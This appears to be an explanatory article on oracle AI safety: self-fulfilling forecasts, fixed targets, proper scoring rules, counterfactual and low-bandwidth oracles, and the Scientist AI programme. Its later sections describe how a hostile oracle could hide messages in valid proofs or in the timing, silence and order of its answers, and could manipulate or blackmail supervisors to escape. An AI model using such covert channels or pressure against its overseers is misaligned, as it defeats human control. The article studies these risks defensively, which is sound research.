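# Mathematical truths and fixed facts as questions for an oracle AI

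## What an oracle is and when its answers feed back

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, an oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

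The proposal is appealing because the machine can do so little. An AI agent with a goal can do harm through any action available to it, whereas an oracle has only its output channel, and its designers can block everything else. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that this containment was perfect and found that a problem remained, because the oracle still affects the world through its answers. A capable oracle might pretend to be benevolent, or bribe or blackmail its supervisors into giving it more control. It might also answer ordinary questions in ways that lead, many steps later, to its release. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and wanted to escape, because a safeguard that works in the hardest case also works in easier ones. They proposed two designs under this assumption. One hides an occasional answer from everyone and rewards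 the oracle only on those occasions, and the other restricts the oracle to a short list of permitted answers.

More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proposed a predictor whose training never rewards it for what its predictions bring about. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they call it disinterested because they aim to give it no stake in the outcome, and they contrast it with earlier work that tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Its predictions can still affect the outcome, because people read them and act on them.

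### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists noticed this problem long before anyone proposed an oracle. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument and adds two everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to that route and fill it.

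The video site has made a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because somebody announced it, and the traffic service has made a self-defeating one. In machine learning, the field of performative prediction studies both kinds, as predictions that change the distribution of what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its first formal framework, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the large body of work since then.

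Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe how the same effect could occur with a question-answering AI. In their example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. People believe it, the company goes bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for an accurate answer. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, point out that a forecast of rising prices and a forecast of falling prices can each come true because people believe it, so accuracy does not determine which one the oracle will give. They fear that an oracle that aims for accuracy would push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

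An oracle's influence on events need not be a fault. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of a person who asks about coming dangers in order to avert them, and so wants the prediction to turn out false once people have heard it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, goes further and argues that people consult an oracle precisely so that its answer will influence them. He worries that more than one answer may be true if announced, which leaves the oracle to choose among them.

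### A linear example

A small calculation shows how the feedback works. Suppose a town holds a fair, and an oracle forecasts how many thousand visitors will come. Write x for the published forecast and y for the number who turn up, and let the two obey

y = a + b·x

Here a is the number of people, in thousands, who would come anyway, and b is the number of extra visitors the forecast attracts for each visitor it predicts. Suppose a = 30 and b = 0.5. If nobody reads the forecast, 30 thousand people come, so the correct forecast is 30. If the town publishes that forecast, 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 thousand people come, and the forecast is wrong.

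A forecast stays correct after it is published if y equals x, so we solve x = a + b·x, which gives x = a/(1 − b) = 60. If the oracle publishes 60, then 60 thousand people arrive. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point because the formula returns it unchanged. The oracle could also reach 60 by publicly correcting its forecast. After 30 it would announce 45, then 52.5, then 56.25, halving the remaining distance to 60 each time.

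Other values of a and b behave quite differently.

| a | b | Correct forecast if nobody reads it | Published forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 only |
| 30 | −0.5 | 30 | 20 only |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | every forecast |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | none |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 only |

A negative b describes a fair that people avoid when they expect a crowd. With b = 1 and a = 0, the crowd always equals the forecast, so the oracle is right whatever it announces, and its forecast alone determines attendance. With b = 1 and a = 30, the crowd always exceeds the forecast by 30 thousand. The last row is the only one where the correct unread forecast is also the only published forecast that comes true. There b is 0, so publishing the forecast doesn't change the crowd, and the target is fixed.

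In this simple model an unread forecast has the same effect as a published forecast of zero, but that need not hold in general. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit after a published forecast equals 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of zero cuts its profit to 4.2, while publishing a forecast of 6 raises it to 7.8. The forecast that comes true is 10.5.

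In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Their theorem doesn't apply to the fourth row of the table only because the size of the crowd has no limit. If the fair were on a site that holds 100 thousand people, a forecast of 100 thousand would come true, even though only 30 thousand would have come without a forecast. A self-consistent forecast also may not exist when the response jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. A forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast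 leads to many, so no forecast can be correct.

More often the trouble is that there are too many correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the true probability becomes

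f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% produces a true probability equal to the forecast. A published 50% produces 47.6%, and a published 70% produces 71.8%. If the forecast is repeatedly updated to match the probability it produces, it falls from 50% towards 10%, or rises from 70% towards 90%. The state of the bank does not determine which of the three self-consistent forecasts the newspaper prints, though depositors would care a great deal which it was. If a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than that change, only one self-consistent forecast exists. Even then, it can be far from the unread forecast, as 60% is from 30%.

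One response is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the fair, the answer would be 30, which is correct for a fair without a forecast. Heitzig objects that the people who asked have read the answer, so it describes a situation that no longer holds. Another response is to require forecasts that match the outcomes they produce. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find such forecasts efficiently, however the predictions influence events. He also constructs a case in which they match outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in them. A good record is therefore weak evidence of a good oracle when its forecasts influence the outcomes. Questions with b = 0 are worth looking for because they avoid both problems.

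### When a target is fixed

A question is safe from feedback if its answer cannot affect what it describes, whether that is natural or social. Morgenstern instead distinguished natural events from social events, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) similarly treats predictions as performative whenever they concern people. Neither distinction reliably identifies the safe questions. Predicting a person's blood type will not change it, but a forecast of next summer's forest fires may lead crews to clear the undergrowth, which could change the fires.

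Boeken and colleagues supply one. Let F be the forecast and Y the target, meaning the quantity, statement or object that the question asks about. The target is fixed, or forecast-invariant in their terminology, if

P(Y | do(F = f)) = P(Y) for every possible forecast f

The left-hand side is the distribution of Y when someone sets the forecast to f, whatever the forecaster believes, and lets everything else follow as it normally would. The right-hand side is the distribution of Y without this intervention. For the fair, setting the forecast to f shifts attendance by b·f, so the two sides are equal for every f only if b is 0.

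The word "do" separates setting a forecast from seeing one. The probability of rain is higher given that a competent meteorologist has forecast it, because the forecast is evidence of rain, but the forecast doesn't affect the weather. If a prankster breaks into the studio and makes the screen show rain, the chance of rain doesn't change. The weather over the next few hours is thus close to a fixed target, even though forecast and outcome are closely correlated. Heitzig draws the same distinction for oracles by treating the report as an intervention, not as evidence. Without this distinction, every informative answer would seem to change its target.

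The full definition in Boeken and colleagues also lets the forecast depend on a condition A. The target "Y given A" is forecast-invariant if P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), and the formula above is the case with no condition. Some questions about society are forecast-invariant only when a condition is added. In their Covid-19 example, no single forecast can be right, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains right even when the government acts on it. Projections of global temperature under different pollution scenarios have the same form.

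Their analysis implies that a fixed target has exactly one correct forecast, so the bank's choice between 10%, 60% and 90% cannot arise. It also implies that if the forecaster knows which quantities influence which, but not how, only forecast-invariance guarantees a correct forecast.

The condition covers only Y, so the answer may still affect other things. For example, a chemist who learns the shape of an enzyme may start a company as a result, but the enzyme's shape stays the same.

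### Four kinds of fixed target

Four kinds of question are the usual candidates, though some fit the definition less neatly than others.

The first is whether a theorem has a proof. An example is whether the standard axioms of mathematics can prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. No chance process determines such a fact, so its distribution puts all its weight on one answer, even if nobody knows which. An oracle's reply can change only what people believe about the fact.

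The output of a stated program is similarly fixed. For example, the text and input of a program that counts the prime numbers below some very large limit determine its result before anyone runs it. Physical constants, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's (roughly 1836), are facts about nature rather than mathematics. The last example is the structure of a protein, the three-dimensional shape into which a particular chain of amino acids folds under stated conditions, such as the shape of an enzyme that a drug is meant to block.

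Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they prepare training data for their predictor. They reserve factual status for direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate, and treat most other text as claims that somebody made. Their aim is to separate facts from assertions, so yesterday's share price would count as a measurement, and tomorrow's is a valid hypothesis even though a forecast can move it.

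The four kinds also differ in how a reader can check an answer. Checking a constant or a protein structure takes laboratory work, and checking a program's output means running the program, where that is feasible. Mathematical answers can take less work to check if they come with formal proofs. An ordinary published proof is written for human experts and skips steps they can fill in. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. For example, if one line reads "A" and another reads "if A then B", a rule permits the line "B".

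A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules. Checking is mechanical even when finding the proof takes years, and the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Everitt and colleagues cite theorem proving as a case where the answer does not affect what counts as correct and a machine can check a proposed proof automatically.

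An oracle that answers only questions about mathematical truths and fixed facts cannot make its answers true by giving them. Are its answers therefore harmless, and are they still worth having?

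## Why a fixed answer gives the machine no reason to steer

The case for fixed targets rests on how designers would score an oracle. Suppose they train it to make the squared error of its answers as small as possible. Write x for the answer and Y for the true value, and let Y have mean μ and variance σ² given everything the oracle knows. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − x)²] = σ² + (μ − x)²

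The variance σ² reflects how uncertain Y is, and (μ − x)² grows as the answer x moves away from μ, the value the oracle expects. If the target is fixed, the answer changes neither μ nor σ², so the oracle can only shrink (μ − x)². That term is zero only when x = μ, so the oracle minimises its expected error only by reporting its true expectation.

The same holds for yes-or-no questions if we count yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose an oracle puts the probability that a conjecture has a proof at 70%. If it reports 0.7, its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 raises this to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. The expected error is lowest at 0.7, and the report has no effect on whether a proof exists.

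### When the answer moves the target

If people act on the answer, both μ and σ² can depend on x, and the oracle has a second way to reduce its error. The newspaper's bank forecast shows how far this can go. If f(p) is again the true probability of a run after the newspaper publishes p, the expected squared error is f(p)·(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))·p², which gives these values:

| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication | Expected squared error |
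|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among forecasts from 0% to 100%, the error is lowest at 100%. An oracle that minimised the error would announce that a run was certain, which would make a run very likely. The announcement would still be inaccurate, since the true probability would be 94.6%. If the chance of a run were 10% whatever the newspaper printed, a forecast of 100% would have an expected error of 0.90, ten times that of the honest forecast of 10%.

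Squared error shares this problem with every other strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if reporting the true expectation is the only way to earn the best expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that all such rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. An oracle whose forecasts affect outcomes can therefore gain by making the world more predictable. Hudson mentions that this could do damage in areas such as inflation, crime and healthcare, and gives human extinction as the worst case, because people are easier to predict once they are dead.

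Even the equivalence of two scoring rules can depend on a fixed target. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a family of proper scoring rules of the form

S(Y, x) = g(x) + (Y − x)·g′(x)

where g is any smooth, strictly convex function and g′ is its slope. Choosing g(x) = x² gives the score 2Yx − x², which differs from the negative squared error, −(Y − x)², only by the term Y². If the oracle cannot influence Y, that term makes no difference and the two scores favour the same answer. For the town fair, however, publishing a forecast of x thousand visitors brings Y = 30 + 0.5x. Squared error is then lowest at the self-consistent forecast of 60, while 2Yx − x² works out at 60x, so the oracle would do best by announcing the largest number it could. Without feedback, both scores are best at 30.

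Hudson describes four ways an oracle could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to do so. The oracle might search through possible forecasts and compare the scores it expects from each. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best records, and so favour those whose forecasts helped to bring about outcomes that were easy to predict. A system trained only on past events might keep seeking high scores once it could influence the events it forecast. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than the small, gradient-based corrections they use today. With a fixed target, none of these routes leads to a better forecast than the honest one, because no forecast can improve its score by changing the target.

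Adding a condition to a question does not always give the same protection. Each forecast of what would happen under an available policy may have a fixed target, but the reader may use the forecasts to choose between policies. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a good outcome has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports honestly, the reader picks the better action and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the better action only a 20% chance, the reader picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

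Hudson's remedy is to consult at least two oracles and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the reader towards a predictable action then gains an oracle nothing, because it raises the other oracles' scores too. Hudson proves that if all the oracles know the true probabilities, the reader ends up with the best action in every equilibrium. For a question whose target is fixed without any condition, one oracle and an ordinary proper scoring rule are enough.

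### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to keep the incentive for honesty even when published answers would move the target. They call their design with occasional hidden answers the counterfactual oracle. Each question carries a small chance of an erasure, in which nobody sees the answer. After an erasure, an automatic system records the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

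R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's output and S is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an erasure occurs once in a hundred questions. The oracle's expected reward is then one hundredth of the score it expects for an unread answer. Dividing every score by a hundred doesn't change which answer is best, so the oracle reports E(F | E), its expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer. The answer cannot affect this expectation. An answer that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would get no reward, since the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

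The design requires users to state the question precisely enough for the automatic system to score the answer, and to protect that system from manipulation. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. Users must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

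To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was which company the question was about. When nobody read the prediction, company number i earned a profit of 26 − i, from 25 down to 0. When people read it, profits followed the rule described earlier, 70% of the base profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erased episodes.

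As the number of erasures increased, the mean squared error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones, because the network had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody read its predictions. For example, if a company would have earned 25 without a published prediction, the network predicts 25, but the company earns 32.5 when that prediction is published. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error for published predictions settles at about 19, however long the training lasts.

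With a fixed target, this gap disappears. If a company earned 100% of its base profit plus 0% of the prediction, the two error curves would coincide. In general, as long as erasures occur at random, a fixed target satisfies

E(F | erased) = E(F | read) = E(F)

Reading the oracle's answer can't change a fixed fact, so an answer that is right if nobody reads it is also right if somebody does. The oracle doesn't need erasures to stay accurate, and consulting a second oracle doesn't make the first one's prediction less accurate. Erasures would still be useful because they stop the oracle from earning a reward by influencing its readers.

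Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend fixed targets for oracles whose answers people always read, such as the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list. They write that good questions for such an oracle have answers that do not depend on whether anyone knows them. They also accept questions where publishing the answer changes the outcome but not which answer is best. For example, if the fair draws 30 thousand people without a forecast and more with one, the answer to "Will more than 10 thousand people come?" is yes in both cases.

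### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities to remove its choice among self-fulfilling answers. Here f(C) is the probability of an event if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) is its probability if the oracle gives no answer.

It might seem enough to require that f(C) belong to C, so that the announced set contains the probability it produces. In the bank example, though, the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass this test, and the oracle would still have to choose between them. Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who settle on part of the announced set and act on that part alone. He requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

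C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them is always contained in all the others. A larger set has more subsets, so the right-hand side can only gain members as C grows. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution for any operation with that property. The oracle must report this smallest solution, so it cannot choose among the solutions.

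If the target is fixed, f(C) is the same number p₀ for every C. The right-hand side is then always the set containing only p₀, so that set is the only solution. The oracle's answer reduces to the single probability that an ordinary forecaster would give.

For moving targets, the width of an interval answer shows how much the feedback matters. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the outcome without any answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated correction would reach. The proof assumes that the reaction to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those to the numbers in it. If visitors to the fair respond in this way and each predicted visitor attracts 0.5 extra visitors, the answer is "between 30 and 60 thousand". If each attracted only 0.1 extra visitors, the interval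 would run from 30 to about 33 thousand. With no feedback, the answer would be exactly 30 thousand.

The method has drawbacks when feedback is strong. Heitzig gives the example of a startup that has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle announced a chance of 10%, 80% or 90%, the announcement would make that figure correct. The smallest solution covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. An alternative rule, which includes every self-fulfilling value, gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so the designers have to decide. The method also requires knowing how people would react to every set the oracle might announce, although the oracle can only observe their reaction to the one it does announce. A question with a fixed target avoids both difficulties because there is only one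 number to estimate.

### One fixed probability for every question

The Scientist AI programme extends the fixed target to the training of the oracle itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The system would learn from a static dataset under an objective its designers set in advance. Training would change only the system's parameters, so it could not improve its score by changing the world.

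They considered it critical that each question have only one valid probability, because a system with several equally good answers could influence events by choosing among them. They worried about questions that ask for the probability of Y given an impossible X. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so it is undefined when X is impossible, and any answer then satisfies the training objective. This matters especially in mathematics, where every false premise is impossible. A question about what would follow if a true theorem were false has no single correct probability, even though all the facts involved are fixed. The proposed system would therefore reject contradictory questions.

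They also argued that a hidden goal would be unlikely to remain in the system's model of the world. The system favours short explanations, and each additional bit halves an explanation's initial probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make an explanation 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate plan would need many more than ten.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues turns this proposal into mathematics. The designers choose a prior P₀, which assigns initial probabilities to different ways the world might be, and a dataset Dₙ of n observations. Together these determine the posterior

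Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

which is the probability of y given x and the data. The training objective J is zero if the predictor Q matches Pₙ on every question, and positive otherwise. The correct answer to any question is thus a fixed number, even if no computer could work it out exactly. A forecast may change whether the bank suffers a run, but it cannot change the posterior that the predictor is learning to match.

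For a statement that follows from the data, such as a provable theorem, the posterior is 1 no matter how hard the proof is to find. A predictor with limited computing power might still output 0.7. Bengio and colleagues prove that one kind of confident error, where the predictor is nearly certain but the posterior is not, becomes vanishingly rare with enough training. Their proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

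#### How the programme treats self-fulfilling answers

Bengio and colleagues separate prediction from publication. For the bank, the predictor would answer a series of hypothetical questions, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 10%, or 50%, or 90%. The answers would be 10%, 47.6% and 90%, each of which is a separate fixed target. A separate program, which they call the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

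q = Q(y | x, do(the published forecast is q))

which means that the predictor would still give q after taking the effects of publication into account. If there are several such forecasts, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. A rule that favoured the least predicted harm would select 10% for the bank. If there are none, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation. Heitzig offers his smallest set as a replacement for this choice. For a question with a fixed target, only one forecast satisfies the equation, so the scaffold has no choice to make.

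The arrangement works only if the predictor does not learn to pursue an outcome of its own, so its training must never reward it for what its answers cause. For the same reason, the designers must not choose between saved versions of the predictor based on their accuracy after release. They may record later events as data for a future training run, but not feed them back into the current one.

To make this requirement precise, they consider ways of rearranging possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no such rearrangement changes its answers. They prove that the posterior has this property, since it depends only on the data and the prior, and the rearrangement changes neither.

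In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers, and any published probability of a step to the right comes true if it lies between 25% and 75%. A predictor could therefore lead the marker to position 10 while remaining accurate, by publishing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. But left and right are interchangeable in this setting, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the marker towards 10 on one side must push it equally towards −10 on the other, and cannot lead it to 10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues note that the symmetry does not rule out steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

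#### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The posterior is an ideal that training only approaches, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen threshold, even with a guardrail that withholds answers predicted to be risky. Their main theorem states that at every stage of training

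probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

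The argument depends on whether R and C really are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns of conversation each, and the predictor wrongly approves every one of those turns. If each error had an independent chance of 1%, all 10,000 would occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, since a real network's errors need not be independent. For C, they argue that nothing steers training toward dangerous predictors if it receives no signal about consequences. Nobody can compute either quantity directly. Adversarial testing could show that R is too large, but could not prove that it is small.

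The theorem also assumes that the prior and the data do not favour harmful outcomes, and that a system matching the posterior perfectly would be safe behind its guardrail. It does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues have also not fully established how their informal ban on consequence-based training relates to the formal property of consequence-invariance. They have proved that the ideal answer does not favour one equivalent future over another, and have given reasons, but no proof, for expecting a real training process to approach that answer safely.

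### The score on this answer alone

All these arguments assume that the oracle optimises only its score on the current answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly require this of oracles whose answers people read, because a series of individually safe answers could add up to a dangerous one. Asking about a fixed fact doesn't guarantee that the oracle will ignore its scores on later questions. Suppose the oracle that puts the probability of a proof at 70% tries to minimise its total error over two questions. If it reports 0.7, its expected error is 0.21, and people then ask an equally hard second question, for a total of 0.42. If it reports 0.9, its expected error rises to 0.25, but people then ask an easy question with an expected error of 0.05, for a total of 0.30. The oracle would then do better by exaggerating, even though its answer has no effect on whether the proof exists.

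## The objection that the machine still picks which truth to tell

An oracle that exaggerates its first answer to get an easier second question has to accept a larger expected error on the first. But two equally correct answers earn the same score, so even a very weak preference about what happens afterwards is enough to determine which one the oracle gives.

The squared-error argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers questions whose answer is a single number, where only one report earns the best score. If people ask for a proof, millions of different answers may earn it. A fixed theorem doesn't determine which proof people receive, so a capable system with aims of its own could choose one that serves those aims.

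### A valid proof that carries a message

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this objection in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy human civilisation. It is trapped in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter that the bottle's owner controls. The owner promises to release the genie into another world if it solves a problem and to destroy it if it fails. The genie cares more about this outcome than about anything else.

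Suppose the owner asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and sets the filter to pass only valid proofs. Christiano pointed out that the genie could send a valid proof that also encodes a threat, which might trick readers into giving the genie more influence. The filter would let it through because the proof is valid. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

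A proof can easily contain such a message. Its author can name the variables freely, prove two intermediate results in either order, or include a result the argument never uses. The first letters of the variable names could spell out words, and a proof checker would still accept the proof.

In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jimrandomh explained that the proof checker already blocks false information, but the danger is that the genie can use every other feature of its answer against the person who asked. If people ask only for a proof, he wrote, the genie will choose one that is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you". *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) raises the same problem for any powerful system that searches for good solutions. The user may get a solution that scores very well, with no guarantee that the system didn't also choose it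 for another purpose.

The objection assumes that the oracle has a purpose its choice of answer could serve, and that it can predict what its readers will do. An oracle with no preference among correct answers would still pick one, but would have no reason to pick a harmful one. Christiano, like Armstrong and O'Rourke, assumed a hostile system.

### Counting the acceptable answers

The number of acceptable answers gives a measure of the oracle's freedom. If people would accept any of N answers, the oracle's choice among them can convey up to

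log₂ N bits

One bit is a choice between two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number. The information that an oracle can send by choosing among possibilities is its choice channel. This is separate from the information in the answer itself, since even a very long answer may leave the oracle no choice.

The prime factors of a number, listed from smallest to largest, are an example. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list, so there is one acceptable answer (N = 1) and the choice channel is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. For 30,030 the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13. The channel would still be 0 bits if each factor had hundreds of digits. However, if the six factors could be listed in any order, there would be 720 acceptable answers, and the oracle could convey about 9.5 bits through its choice of order.

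Suppose people ask whether a theorem has a proof of under a million lines. The oracle may answer yes or no, or say it couldn't settle the question, and an automatic check catches any false yes or no. If the true answer is yes and the oracle knows it, the oracle can either say so or pretend to have failed. This choice can convey up to 1 bit, but it conveys less if the oracle often really does fail, because readers can't tell real failures from pretended ones.

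Another reader of Christiano's post observed that some checks work in only one direction. For example, a school can confirm that a proposed timetable meets a long list of requirements by going through the list, but there may be no comparably quick way to confirm that no timetable meets them all. An oracle that reports that no such timetable exists could therefore be hiding one.

A long proof leaves the oracle far more freedom. If it has 500 places where either of two equivalent steps would do, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ acceptable proofs, and the choice channel is 500 bits. Five bits are enough to specify any letter of the alphabet, so the oracle could hide 100 letters in the proof, or about twenty words of English.

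The number of bits measures how many alternatives the oracle has, but not how much they differ. A single bit could be a choice between two spellings or between two drugs. Still, bits and danger are roughly connected. Suppose an acceptable answer that nobody has selected for its side effects has probability p of being dangerous. The probability that at least one of N such answers is dangerous is at most N × p, so b bits of choice multiply the risk by at most 2ᵇ. If p is one in a million, 1 bit raises the risk to at most two in a million, and 10 bits raise it to at most about one in a thousand. With 500 bits the bound gives no reassurance. If p is high, the answer is risky even when the oracle has no choice.

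### Content, style, timing, silence and order

An oracle can vary more than the content of its answer. The table gives an illustrative size for each channel.

| What the oracle varies | Example | Alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Either of two equivalent steps at 500 places in a proof | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 |
| Length and style | Adding between 0 and 1,023 unnecessary lines | 1,024 | 10 |
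| Timing | Answering in any second of a ten-minute period | 600 | 9.2 |
| Silence | Giving a proof or claiming to have found none | 2 | 1 |
| Order | Solving 20 open problems in any order | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 |

If the oracle can make these choices independently, the numbers of alternatives multiply, so the bits add. The oracle has no choice about the content of an ordered list of prime factors, but it could still convey 9.2 bits by choosing which second to answer in.

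Christiano closed the timing channel by having the filter accept messages only during the first ten minutes and always report after exactly ten minutes. His filter could also withhold the proof and report only whether it had received a valid one, which would hide the proof's content, length and style. He proposed rebuilding a proof from many such reports, though he later wrote that this scheme doesn't work.

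Silence is harder to deal with, because people would have to know what the oracle could have answered. A genie that can't find a proof can't make the filter report yes. A genie that has found one can choose whether the filter reports yes or no, and when it reports no, people can't tell whether the genie failed or withheld a proof. By choosing when to falsely claim failure, an oracle could send up to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, over 8,000 questions that it could answer.

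The order of an oracle's answers can matter even if the answers contain no hidden message. For example, an oracle that could solve many open problems might start with the one most useful for breaking codes. Each proof might be harmless to read, but the oracle would have influenced which technology people developed first. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, accepts that restricting an oracle's output does not stop it from steering human development through the content of its answers. People can remove the oracle's choice of order by setting one problem at a time, but then they must decide which problems are worth trying.

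### Restricting the oracle to a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle was an early reply to this objection. As Armstrong and O'Rourke describe it, the designers draw up a list L of permitted answers and make sure none of them could lead to the oracle's escape. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single yes-or-no question. To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

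If the list has |L| entries, the oracle's choice can convey at most log₂ |L| bits, even if the answer is false or nobody can check it. The designers still have to control the timing of the answer and either prevent the oracle from staying silent or count silence as an entry.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such an oracle would need much longer to manipulate anyone, but each question gives it another chance to pass on part of a secret message. Letting it give a probability to three significant figures increases the risk from each answer, though people may need fewer follow-up questions. A probability to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it can convey about 10 bits, roughly as much as six three-way answers.

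Armstrong offered prizes for safe and useful questions in *Contest* (2019). His example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle names one project, people fund it along with another picked at random, and they reward the oracle if they judge after a year that its choice did better. Choosing from a million projects takes about 20 bits, so the oracle has considerable freedom even when limited to this list. Armstrong acknowledged that the design makes the oracle less useful, because people can no longer ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify their terms.

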